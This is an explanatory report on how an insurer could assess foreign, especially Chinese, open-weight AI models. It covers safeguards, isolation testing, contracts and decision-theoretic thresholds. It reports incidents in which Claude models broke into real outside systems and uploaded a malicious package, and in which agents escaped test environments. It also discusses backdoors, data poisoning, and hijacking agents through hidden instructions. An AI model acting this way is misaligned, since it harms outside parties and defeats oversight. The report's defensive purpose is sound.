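The chairmen therefore want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports this as part of 12 recommendations, which also include an American programme to build open-weight models. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies quoted in the article, expects companies to ignore security whenever that lowers their initial costs.

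Airbnb said publicly that it chose Qwen over American models because it is "fast and cheap", a remark that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted back to the company in April. The chairmen accept much of the business case for Chinese models. In July they wrote to DoorDash that companies may choose these models for their capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). In their November report, they concede that American developers had not yet matched the combination of price, performance and flexibility.

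The Huawei comparison works only in part. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes the terms for later versions, so Airbnb has more control over when its model changes than a customer of a hosted American model does. But a company that wants the next version has to accept its terms. DoorDash's answers also suggest that dependence comes mostly from how a company builds a model into its systems, so an American model embedded as deeply would presumably take about as long to replace.

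The committees' argument about tracing is stronger. A carrier can find its Huawei radios by inspecting its masts, but a company that buys a product such as Composer 2 may never learn that Anysphere built it on a Chinese model.

Chinese commentators had attacked the inquiry in August, after the committees wrote to DoorDash. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party-owned newspaper Global Times, quotes Xiang Ligang, the head of a technology industry alliance, who called the inquiry "brazen interference in companies' normal commercial decisions" and predicted higher costs for American companies and consumers. Li Yong, of the China Society for WTO Studies, said that American politicians were partly protecting leading American AI companies, and pointed out that anyone can download open-weight models and run them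 on their own machines.

Both sides have something to gain, since the chairmen want customers to have an American alternative and the Global Times defends Chinese exporters. Li is right that self-hosting addresses one of the main security worries, and the committees accept that a company is much less likely to send user data directly to China if it runs the model on American servers. But self-hosting does not address their other objection, that the developer's choices still shape the model wherever it runs.

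### What each safeguard can do

The insurer can combine several ordinary safeguards. Each one leaves a risk that another has to cover, or that the insurer has to accept.

| Safeguard | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosting | Customer data reaching the developer; sudden withdrawal of the service | Anything the model learned in training, including a backdoor |
| Network isolation | The system contacting outside computers | Harm through permitted routes, such as a wrong letter |
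| Limited data and permissions | The size of a leak or a wrong action | Misuse of the access that remains |
| Fixed versions | Changes that nobody has tested | Faults already present |
| Logging | Slow discovery of a fault and its victims | Harm done before anyone looks |
| Human approval | Mistakes a reviewer can see | Mistakes that are hidden or that a hurried reviewer misses |
| Contract terms | Unannounced changes; part of the cost of a failure | The failure itself, and losses the supplier won't or can't pay |
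| Tested replacement | Time spent with a faulty or unavailable system | Faults that both systems share |

Self-hosting matters most when an organisation is worried about who can demand its data. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) explains that analysts often cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires the country's companies to assist state intelligence work. If the insurer runs the model on its own machines and sends nothing to the developer, the developer has no claims files to hand over. If the insurer rents an open-weight model from a cloud company, the data still leaves its premises, and the insurer has to trust that company.

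Moving a model to another host does not change what it learned. For *Europe, we have a problem*, the French commentator Mendès France (2026) asked models offered by European companies about subjects sensitive in Beijing, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and collected more than 4,400 answers. One of the models was Z.ai's GLM, which the French company Mistral offers alongside its own models. Mendès France classed 64% of GLM's answers in Chinese and 47% of those in English as propaganda or refusals.

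One person classified the responses, and the questions were chosen to provoke such answers, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary work. Mistral Medium, a French model, had the same problem. When Mendès France asked it in Chinese about the camps in Xinjiang, it denied that they existed or answered "no" 69 times out of 70. It never did so in French or English. An insurer that switched from GLM to a European model because of such answers would still have to test the new model in every language it uses.

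### Isolation that nobody checked

Network isolation prevents the computer that runs a model from contacting other computers. Buyers use it even with models from their own country. According to IANS, a Chinese military project specified that its models, which came from four Chinese developers, should run on a network with no internet connection.

Isolation protects outside systems only if it is configured correctly. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

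Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The testers had also made a mistake, which a working barrier would have kept harmless. Neither an instruction telling a model it is in a simulation nor an outdated network diagram is a barrier. An insurer with a small IT department can make the same mistake as a leading AI company.

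The insurer can check its own isolation in an afternoon:

1. Block every outgoing connection by default, using a firewall outside the machine that runs the model, and write down the few exceptions.
2. From inside that machine, try to reach a public website, a software repository, an outside name server (which translates web addresses and can carry stolen data) and an internal system that the model has no business using. Every attempt should fail.
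3. Look for those attempts in the firewall's log. If they are missing, the insurer would not notice a real attempt either.
4. Repeat the test after every change to the network, and have somebody do it who did not build the set-up.

Staff often open an exception for a good reason, such as installing an update, and then forget to close it, so a test from March shows little about the network in November.

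### Limiting what a system can do

An insurer can't completely isolate a claims agent, because the agent has to read estimates from garages and send payments, but the insurer can limit the damage a fault or hijacking could do. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that data is especially easy to steal through an agent that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Removing any one of these blocks the usual way of stealing data through an agent. The insurer could have one agent read the garages' estimates without access to customers' medical files, and have a clerk handle any outgoing message based on those estimates.

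Spending limits work much the same way. Suppose the payment system lets the agent pay at most $300 per claim and $5,000 a day. If the agent goes wrong over a weekend, it can pay out no more than $10,000, whether the cause is a misread figure, a hidden instruction in an estimate or a backdoor. The insurer can rely on this limit without knowing anything about the model's training.

The payment system has to enforce the limit, because a hijacked agent can ignore a limit that the insurer has only written into its instructions. The agent must also be unable to raise its own limit or add a new payee. Even then, a fraudster could take $300 a day for months without reaching the limit, so someone has to review the agent's payments.

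### Reviewers and records

How much human approval helps depends on the share of mistakes that people catch. In the insurer's test, the clerks caught ten of the 12 faulty letters among 600. If they had more letters and less time and caught only half, then even with the same model, one letter in 100 would reach a customer with a serious mistake, twice the rate the directors allow.

The insurer can measure this by mixing a few deliberately faulty drafts into the clerks' work and removing them before anyone posts them. Airports test security staff in a similar way, using software that adds a weapon to the X-ray image of a harmless bag. If the clerks find 18 of 20 planted faults in October and 11 of 20 in November, they probably need more time.

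Approval protects less well against omissions. A clerk who checks a letter against the claims file can spot a wrong date, but one who reads only the model's summary can't tell that it left out a second injured passenger. Somebody should compare a random sample of summaries with the original files.

Logs help the insurer find out who was affected. If a clerk discovers in November that the model misreads handwritten figures, the insurer can look up every letter based on a handwritten form since March and correct those that are wrong. To do this, it needs to have recorded the model version, instructions, input and output for each letter, and to keep the log where the agent cannot alter it. The log will contain customers' personal details, so it also needs protection.

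A log can prevent harm only if someone reads it. If the insurer checks 200 random letters a month and the model gets 1% of all letters wrong, the chance of seeing at least one faulty letter in a month is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If the fault affects one letter in 1,000, the chance is only 18%. A fault that rare could therefore continue for several months before it appeared in a sample, and a customer complaint might well reveal it sooner.

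Fixing the model's version keeps these measurements meaningful. With a downloaded model, the insurer can check before each start that the file's hash has not changed. It should still install security updates for the software that runs the model, since attackers can exploit old flaws, and repeat a short test after each update. With a hosted model, the insurer can fix the version only if the host offers that option and keeps its promise not to change the model.

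### What a contract can and can't do

A contract can make a supplier's promises enforceable. For a hosted model, the insurer would want at least these terms:

- Changes: written notice, say 60 days before a new version, a new base model or a new subcontractor, with the old version available in the meantime.
- Data: no training on the insurer's documents, and deletion after an agreed period.
- Faults: prompt notice of security breaches and of serious errors that other customers have found.
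- Liability: who pays for which kinds of loss, up to what amount, and in which country's courts.
- Leaving: a right to end the contract without a penalty if a change fails the insurer's tests.

Even with a notice clause, the insurer has to compare old and new replies, because the supplier might make a change without announcing it. If the comparison and follow-up questions reveal a different model, the clause gives the insurer a right to leave or claim damages, so it doesn't have to argue about what the supplier meant by "the service".

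Suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer has paid in the past year. If the insurer pays $40,000 a year and a fault in the model costs it $400,000 in wrong payments and corrections, this limit leaves it with at least $360,000 of the loss. The insurer may struggle to collect even the $40,000 from a foreign supplier with no assets in the insurer's country. If the insurer can't negotiate a higher limit, as small buyers often can't, a spending cap on the agent may protect it better than any contract terms it can get.

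Users of free downloads usually have even less protection. Open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which Alibaba has used for many Qwen models, offer no warranty and exclude most liability. A company in Airbnb's or DoorDash's position therefore carries nearly all the risk of a fault in the model, unless a cloud company or another supplier has agreed to share it.

### A replacement that works

DoorDash's estimates show why the insurer should plan a replacement before it needs one. A model is easy to replace when a program sends it a plain request and a person reads the answer. Replacement takes longer when staff have fine-tuned the model, adjusted their instructions to its habits, or written other software that needs its answers in a particular format. A company that handled 80,000 exchanges a day and needed six months to replace a faulty model would put about 14.6 million exchanges through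 it in that time, unless the company could switch the service off.

The insurer may have to replace a model for reasons unrelated to its quality. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of American restrictions. Contractors would have to remove Chinese models from their federal work if Congress adopted the House committees' recommendation.

A written plan may fail when it is needed, so the insurer could send all its letters through the old model for one day every three months to check that the account, the instructions and the connection to the claims software still work. It should also run its standard test files on the old model, since its host may have updated it.

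The replacement should differ from the main system in whatever respect worries the insurer. A company that used Kimi K2.5 and kept Composer 2 in reserve would have had two suppliers but one underlying model, so both systems could have had the same fault. Two different models hosted by the same cloud company would both stop if that company's service failed. For some tasks, the best replacement is a manual process, with a clerk using paper forms.

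### Trying a system where it can do little harm

The European Union is testing Chinese models under tight restrictions. In October 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) confirmed that they were testing Chinese open-weight models (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). The JRC's tests are part of a wider study of models' capabilities, limitations and risks. The study also covers American and European systems, so the JRC can see whether a weakness is particular to the Chinese ones.

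The JRC runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers. It has not asked their developers for special access or licences, and the Commission does not plan to use the models in its daily work. The researchers can therefore learn a good deal about the models without trusting the developers, and a wrong answer affects nobody outside the study.

A buyer should not treat these tests as approval. A Commission official said safety and security were not the main focus of the JRC's work, and neither body had announced results when it confirmed the tests. A model that works well on an isolated machine could also behave differently once it has tools and reads text from strangers.

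ENISA and the JRC are building a platform that will partly address this by letting organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and health try AI tools on mock networks. It is due by the end of 2026. The European Commission announced the platform in July, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments in several cases. In one case, an OpenAI agent hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The Commission also plans a new EU capacity for evaluating models, which it expects to be working in 2027 (European Commission, 2026).

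The insurer could run a smaller trial of its own, often called shadow mode. Its staff would keep using the present model for real letters. Each working day, the new model would also draft 30 of the same letters on an isolated machine, and a clerk would mark those drafts without sending them. After 42 working days, the insurer would have 1,260 marked letters, the number its directors' limit requires if the trial allows two failures. Because the letters would come from current work, they would include any new forms and odd requests that arrived during those two months.

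Shadow mode takes up a clerk's time marking drafts that nobody will use. It also can't show how people behave when they rely on the system. Clerks who know that a draft is part of a trial may read it more carefully than they would read the hundredth real one of the week. If the drafts pass, the insurer could use the system for one simple kind of real letter, with a clerk checking each one, before adding other kinds.

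Before the trial starts, the insurer should decide when and how it will end. Otherwise staff may come to depend on an unapproved model because it is convenient and the trial never formally stopped. The plan should specify the end date, the pass mark and the person who decides, as well as what happens to the machine and the customer data if that person rejects the model.

### Refusing a system

An organisation can refuse to use the system, as Australia's federal government did with DeepSeek in February 2025. The Department of Home Affairs ordered government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems and devices and to prevent further use. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, called the risk to national security unacceptable and said the decision was not about the company's country. The order did not cover citizens' own phones.

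A ban like this is quick and easy to explain, and the government did not have to prove that DeepSeek had misused anyone's data. A government has alternatives, and losing one chatbot does it little harm compared with a leak of official papers. But a ban on a named product can miss the same model under another name. An agency could remove the DeepSeek app from every phone and still buy software with a DeepSeek model built into it. To enforce a ban on the model itself, the agency would have to ask its vendors which models their products use.

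An organisation can also refuse only part of a system. If its only worry is its data, it could block the app and still test the downloaded weights on its own machines, as the JRC does with Chinese models.

The US Defense Department refused a system for a different reason, a dispute over how it could be used. In February 2026 the department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted that nobody use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

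Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck one down in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In Washington, the federal appeals court upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one.

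That second designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, arguing in its petition that the judges had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (quoted in Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse predicted that all its judges would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

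The two sides disagreed about what the military should be free to do with the model, so better testing would not have ended the dispute. The department also had an operational worry that other buyers might share. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and the majority took seriously the possibility that a model could shut down during a military operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department* that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty the department should not have to accept.

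Anthropic's lawyer replied that the department could simply stop buying the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is a strong argument against the designation, but not against using another supplier. Declining to buy protects a customer's own operations, while the designation also restricts the department's contractors, and Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business. The majority held that the risk extended to contractors' use of Claude in the department's information systems, which is a reason to do more than stop buying. The two courts disagree about whether that was the real motive. Lin noted that the department had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation and thought this inconsistent with a "genuine fear" of sabotage, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*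 (2026) reports.

If an insurer rents Claude to draft letters, the supply chain risk label is poor evidence about the quality of those letters. If the insurer also works for the Defense Department, it needs legal advice on where it may still use the model. Such a label can restrict less than its name suggests. Government lawyers told the court that, under the designation Lin later struck down, contractors could still use Claude in work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley.

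The Defense Department and Anthropic also disagreed about whether their contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation that was already under way. The insurer can avoid a similar, smaller dispute by reading the developer's usage policy before it signs. If the policy restricts "automated decisions about individuals", for example, the insurer should ask in writing whether that includes approving a $200 claim for a broken windscreen, and have the answer added to the contract.

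## How can incomplete evidence be turned into a decision?

By this point the insurer may have part of a supplier's record, test results with known gaps, and a few safeguards that it trusts. It still has to say yes or no, and two careful people with the same file can disagree because they follow different decision rules. One might weigh expected costs against benefits, while another guards against the worst credible outcome or refuses every supplier from a certain country.

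### Weighing expected costs against benefits

Suppose the foreign developer's system would be worth $300,000 a year to the insurer, but a serious hidden defect, such as a backdoor that exposes every customer's medical file, would cost it $20 million. Before any further checks, the insurer uses what it knows of the developer to estimate a 2% chance of such a defect. This estimate is called its prior. For simplicity, assume that a defect would do all its damage within a year and that the insurer gets the $300,000 either way.

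The expected loss is the chance of a defect times its cost, 0.02 × $20 million = $400,000. That is more than the $300,000 benefit, so the insurer declines. It would break even if the chance were $300,000 / $20 million, or 1.5%.

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, stated this rule in a general form. The decision-maker assigns a prior probability to each possible state of the world, then chooses the procedure with the lowest average risk. That risk includes the cost of gathering evidence, so a quick check can be better than a thorough one.

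The rule accounts for how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. But it can mislead an organisation that could not survive the loss. If the insurer has $10 million in reserves, a 1% chance of losing $20 million is much worse for it than a certain cost of $200,000. The insurer can correct for this by including the collapse of the company in its estimate of the loss, or by refusing any arrangement that could bankrupt it.

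### What a passed review changes

Now suppose an outside reviewer offers to examine the system first. The reviewer catches 60% of defective systems and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 systems like this one, 200 would be defective and the reviewer would pass 80 of them. The reviewer would also pass 9,310 of the 9,800 sound ones. So 80 of the 9,390 systems that pass are defective, or about 0.85%. If p is the prior, c the share of defective systems caught and f the share of sound systems flagged, then

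P(defect after a pass) = (1 − c)p / [(1 − c)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)].

If the system passes review, the expected loss is about $170,000, so the insurer adopts it. If the reviewer flags the system, the chance of a defect rises to about 20% and the insurer declines, even though four out of five flagged systems are sound.

The system has a 93.9% chance of passing, and a pass leaves the insurer about $130,000 better off on average than declining would. The option to review first is therefore worth about $122,000, before subtracting the cost of the review.

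The engineer Ronald Howard worked out this kind of value in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He asked what a decision-maker should pay an imaginary clairvoyant to remove an uncertainty completely. With a clairvoyant's help, the insurer would adopt in the 98% of cases where the system is sound and gain $300,000 each time. The clairvoyant would therefore be worth $294,000 to the insurer, which is the most that any real review could be worth.

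Howard also showed that the largest uncertainty need not be the one most worth resolving. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. The range of uncertainty is only twice as wide for the rivals' bid as for the costs, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much, because the company can use it to decide whether to win the contract. The insurer should investigate whatever could change its decision. An exact count of the developer's training documents would remove a lot of uncertainty but probably wouldn't change that decision.

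Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient, test first or do nothing. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two threshold probabilities, and a test is worth considering only when the probability of disease lies between them. The National Academies give the example of an exercise test that many doctors would not use for diagnosis, because disease is 98% likely after an abnormal result and still 76% likely after a normal one.

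If the review is free, it can change the insurer's decision only when the prior is between about 0.13% and 3.5%. Below that range the insurer would adopt even a flagged system, and above it the insurer would decline even one that passed. If the review costs $50,000, it is worth buying only when the prior is between about 0.55% and 2.9%.

### When the same review gives a different answer

The table shows how the result depends on the prior, the safeguards and the quality of the review. The safeguards cap the loss at $2 million but reduce the yearly benefit to $250,000, because staff have to check more of the work.

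| Case | Chance of a defect before review | Chance after a pass | Expected loss after a pass | Decision after a pass | Value of the review, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% | 0.85% | $170,000 | Adopt | $122,000 |
| Less trusted supplier | 10% | 4.5% | $894,000 | Decline | $0 |
| Less trusted supplier, with safeguards | 10% | 4.5% | $89,000 | Adopt | $94,000 |
| Original supplier, with safeguards | 2% | 0.85% | $17,000 | Adopt | $9,000 |
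| Original supplier, uninformative review | 2% | 2% | $400,000 | Decline | $0 |

With a 10% prior, the insurer declines whatever the reviewer finds, so it should not pay for this review. With the safeguards, it could adopt even without a review, since the expected loss of $200,000 (10% of $2 million) is less than the $250,000 benefit. In the original supplier's case, the safeguards alone are worth $210,000 a year compared with declining, which is more than the review alone is worth. An insurer that can afford only one should therefore choose the safeguards, provided they cap the loss.

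In the last row, the reviewer is no more likely to flag a defective system than a sound one, so a pass leaves the chance of a defect at 2%. A tester with only black-box access is in this position when looking for a backdoor like the one Goldwasser and colleagues described. The review could still be good at finding ordinary mistakes, so the insurer needs a separate catch rate for each kind of defect.

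A buyer can sometimes get more out of a review by changing its pass mark. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many tests give a graded result, and that doctors who treat such a test as a fixed pass or fail will test too little. Suppose the insurer's reviewer produces a suspicion score, and a stricter pass mark would catch 95% of defective systems but wrongly flag 40% of sound ones. With a 10% prior, a pass would leave a 0.9% chance of a defect, and the review would be worth about $64,000 instead of nothing. The stricter mark is also better at a 2% prior, because missing a defect costs much more than wrongly rejecting a sound system.

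A review that is worth nothing alone can still be worth buying as the first of several. *The Value of Sequential Information*, published in *Management Science*, explains that an early result helps a buyer decide whether to pay for more. If the prior chance of a defect is 10%, three independent passes from reviews like the original one would reduce it to about 0.8%, and the insurer could stop buying reviews at the first flag. If each review cost $20,000, the plan would be worth about $51,000 after costs. But three reviewers who use the same method will tend to miss the same defects, so their passes would count for little more than one.

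### Guarding against the worst credible outcome

Wald thought that people usually don't know the prior, and that in many problems none exists. In those cases he considered it generally reasonable to choose the procedure whose greatest possible risk is smallest, a rule called minimax (or maximin, when stated in terms of gains). Under this rule the insurer declines, because adopting could leave it $19.7 million worse off and declining leaves it where it is. A passed review doesn't change the decision, because the reviewer could have missed the defect.

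Wald also showed that, under fairly general conditions, minimax leads to the same choice as minimising average loss under the least favourable prior. An insurer that declines to cover a system after it passes is therefore acting as if it had put the chance of a defect above 3.5%, even if it refuses to name a figure.

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975), a criticism of John Rawls's theory of justice, makes the classic objection to the rule. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, someone who follows the rule strictly must stay in New York, however small the risk, and can never cross a street. In the insurer's case, the rule leads to the same decision whether the chance of a defect is 2% or one in a billion.

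Harsanyi concluded that maximin is sensible only where it roughly agrees with weighing expected costs and benefits. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) also thinks it is usually a bad rule for regulators, but finds it attractive under some conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also support eliminating those cases.

The better arguments for the rule concern people who can't estimate the chances or who care especially about bad outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* treats these as separate positions. Someone without a precise probability may decide to act as though the odds were unfavourable, while someone else may give the worst scenarios extra weight because of how bad they are. The second position seems reasonable for an insurer holding medical records, since its customers can't make a leaked diagnosis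 private again.

The decision depends heavily on which outcomes count as credible. Hopster, a philosopher who writes about precaution under climate uncertainty, notes that scholars of precaution agree it is warranted only against realistic possibilities. A backdoor is a realistic possibility because researchers have planted them with a few hundred documents. An insurer doesn't need to take precautions against a $20 million theft by a model that drafts letters on an isolated machine if it has tested the isolation and the model can't make payments.

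This suggests that worst-case thinking is more useful for choosing how far to limit the loss. The insurer can cap the loss from any fault at what it could survive, set the model's permissions accordingly, and then weigh costs and benefits within that limit. It should apply the same thinking to the model it now rents, because if that model could also have a $20 million defect, declining the new one does not avoid the worst case.

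### Excluding a whole category

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers fix in advance, with standards, whose content officials or courts work out after people have acted. "Use no model from country X" is a rule, and "use no unsafe model" is a standard. The rule is easy to apply once it is written, and a persuasive supplier can't argue its way past it. But Kaplow notes that rules can cover cases they shouldn't and miss cases they should cover.

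Excluding a whole category of systems works well when belonging to it practically settles the decision. Suppose the insurer had good reason to believe that 4% of systems from one country had a $20 million defect. Because 4% is above the 3.5% threshold, the insurer would decline a system even after it passed review, so a ban would give the same result and save the cost of reviewing. If the figure were 3%, a pass would reduce it to 1.3% and the insurer would adopt the system. A ban would then lose an option worth about $40,000 per system before the cost of the review.

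Nobody has published defect rates by country that would justify either figure. The category also has to be relevant to the risk. A supplier's country matters a great deal if the worry is that a foreign government will demand data from a host under its control, but much less if the worry is misread handwriting. A ban based on the supplier's country also misses products like Composer 2, an American tool built on a Chinese model.

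The strongest argument for exclusion is that buyers can cause harm collectively even when each one decides sensibly. The House Homeland Security Committee gives the example of DJI's cheap Chinese drones, which spread among police departments, farmers, builders and power companies before the federal government moved to restrict new foreign-made models in December 2025. A farmer comparing prices had no reason to consider national dependence. This argument supports a government rule, but it gives a single insurer less reason to impose its own, because one company's refusal would hardly change how dependent the country is.

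### Counting losses that fall on other people

Even if its arithmetic is correct, the insurer can make the wrong decision by leaving out other people's losses. Suppose that, of the $20 million, the insurer would pay $4 million in fines, refunds and repairs, and customers would bear the other $16 million through fraud, distress and lost claims. If the insurer counts only its own share, its expected loss is 2% of $4 million, or $80,000. It would then adopt the system without a review, and would still adopt it at any chance of a defect below 7.5%.

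The public can also bear the loss, as American taxpayers did when they paid to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from carriers' networks. A carrier that counted only its own costs when it bought the equipment would have left out most of that expense.

In a 1980 paper in the same collection, Howard argued that nobody may impose a large risk on other people without their consent. Anyone challenged over such a risk would have to show that they had insurance to cover the damages. Howard was writing about risks of death, and money is a poor remedy for some harms, but the proposal is a useful test here. At a 2% risk, insuring the customers' $16 million would cost at least $320,000 a year, more than the system is worth. If the system passed a review, the fair premium would fall to about $136,000, which the insurer could pay and still gain from using the system.

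If the insurer can't buy cover or set money aside, it should at least use the full $20 million in its calculation. It should also ask whether customers know about the risk and can refuse it, for example by having a clerk handle their claim without the system.

### The objection that the priors are guesses

The insurer's 2% is a guess, because nobody has a reliable count of how often commercial models contain serious hidden defects. The decimal places in 0.85% can make it look like a measurement. *Knightian Uncertainty* describes situations in which people can list the bad outcomes but can't assign them probabilities, and suggests that AI may present some. Theorists don't agree on how to handle such situations. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the essay's closing paragraphs a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

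The insurer can do a good deal without an exact figure, because it only needs to know which side of a threshold the true value is on. Starting from the original example, adopting after a pass stops being worthwhile if any one of these is true:

- The prior is above 3.5%.
- The review catches fewer than 29% of defective systems.
- The loss would be more than about $35 million.

The insurer can then look for evidence about whichever figure is closest to its limit. For example, if users had found no such defect in 100 comparable systems, and would have noticed one if it were there, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 3%, which is just low enough.

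Several small errors can also combine to change the decision. With a 3% prior and a review that catches 45% of defective systems, neither figure crosses its limit, but a pass still leaves a 1.8% chance of a defect, so the insurer should decline. The insurer should therefore test unfavourable combinations as well as varying one figure at a time.

If the plausible range includes both answers, the insurer has to decide how cautious to be. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) suggests that officials consider several methods for such cases, including robust decision making, which looks for a choice that does tolerably well in many scenarios. Another is α-maxmin, which puts a weight α on the least favourable estimate and 1 − α on the most favourable. Suppose the insurer can say only that the prior is between 0.5% and 5%. After a pass, adopting is worth about $258,000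 at the favourable end and −$134,000 at the other, so it adopts if

258(1 − α) − 134α > 0, or α < 0.66.

Choosing α and the range still takes judgement. But it is easier for the directors to argue about whether to give the bad end two-thirds of the weight than about whether the system "feels safe".

### Choosing steps that can be undone

A wrong guess matters less if the insurer can easily correct it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, that must decide whether to keep funding the safety controls and evidence it would need for a later decision about deploying a product. The company can resume this work if it halts it, but it can't always undo the harm from a deployed product.

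The insurer can estimate the value of being able to leave. Suppose the less trusted system passes its review, leaving a 4.5% chance of a defect that would do $20 million of damage, spread evenly over the year. If staff notice the defect after one month and switch the system off at once, the damage is about $1.7 million and the expected loss is about $75,000, so the insurer can adopt the system. If the insurer instead needs six months after noticing the defect to replace the system, which IANS reports is how long DoorDash estimated for one of its models, the expected loss is about $521,000 and the insurer should decline. A right to cancel wouldn't help if the defect leaked every medical file on the first day.

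Starting small can also mislead, as Srivastava (2026) shows with an invented refund system in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*. One refund in a hundred is unsafe and costs $200, and the company accepts losses of up to $300,000 a year. At 300 cases a day, expected losses are $219,000 a year even with no controls. At 1,644 cases a day, controls have to stop about 75% of unsafe refunds to keep losses within the limit. The company's reviewers can check only 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see, so they stop 31% of all unsafe refunds. A successful pilot would have revealed little about this shortfall. The company could expand to about 920 cases a day and stay within its limit, but it would need more reviewers to go further.

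Srivastava therefore treats each combination of use, authority and volume as a separate decision. Evidence from a system that only makes recommendations never counts as evidence for one that acts alone. A safeguard gets credit only for the effectiveness shown in tests, taken at the lower end of the confidence interval. Clerks who caught 10 of 12 faulty letters would therefore get credit for catching 56%, rather than the observed 83%. The framework's examples are all synthetic and its cut-offs still need testing in real organisations, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the specific numbers.

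### A procedure, and when to stop

An organisation can combine these rules in the following order:

1. Define the use. Write down the model version, the job, the permissions, the number of cases and the people affected.
2. Apply the exclusions. Reject anything the law forbids and anything the organisation has ruled out in advance, whatever the expected savings.
3. Count the whole loss, including what customers and the public would bear. If the organisation could neither survive the loss nor compensate the people harmed, it should shrink the use before going further.
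4. Add the safeguards that limit the loss most for their cost, test them, and recalculate the loss and the benefit.
5. Write down a range for the chance of a serious defect, with a reason for each end, and work out where the decision flips.
6. Buy a check only if a possible result would change the decision and the check costs less than it is worth. Fix the pass mark before anyone sees the result.
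7. Update the estimate and decide. Treat a missing result as missing, not as a pass. If the range still includes both answers, choose a smaller use that the organisation can reverse, or decline.
8. Expand one step at a time, with new evidence for each increase in volume or authority.

The organisation should write its stopping conditions before the system goes live, when nobody yet depends on it. For the insurer, these could be reasons to switch the system off the same day:

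- The system acts outside its permissions, or someone finds a working backdoor.
- A safeguard that the decision relied on fails, such as the network isolation, the payment limit or the log.
- Serious errors reach customers at a rate above the directors' limit.
- A new law, court order or licence term forbids the use.

Other events call for suspending the affected use until someone has repeated the relevant checks:

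- The supplier changes the model, or the insurer can no longer confirm which version is running.
- The system fails a test that it passed before. Srivastava withdraws credit for a safeguard in this situation, even if the earlier pass was convincing.
- The tests are too old. Srivastava's framework uses a limit of 180 days, which is a policy choice and not a measured one.
- The number of cases grows beyond what the reviewers can handle.
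- New evidence about the supplier pushes the estimated chance of a defect past the point where the decision flips.

Conditions like these work only if somebody acts on them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much it could reduce expected loss if people used it optimally. Organisations often don't use it that way. In a deployment described in *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), evaluators produced findings every fortnight, but the company changed the live system only three times. Critical failures rose for six weeks after an April release before they fell. The company may have bundled its changes into a few releases, but the failures continued in the meantime.

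The insurer should therefore name a person who can switch the system off without asking permission, and a deputy to cover holidays. Neither should have a bonus that depends on the savings. To restart the system, the insurer should require a written explanation of what caused the failure, a repeat of the test that failed, and approval from someone other than the manager who wants the system back.
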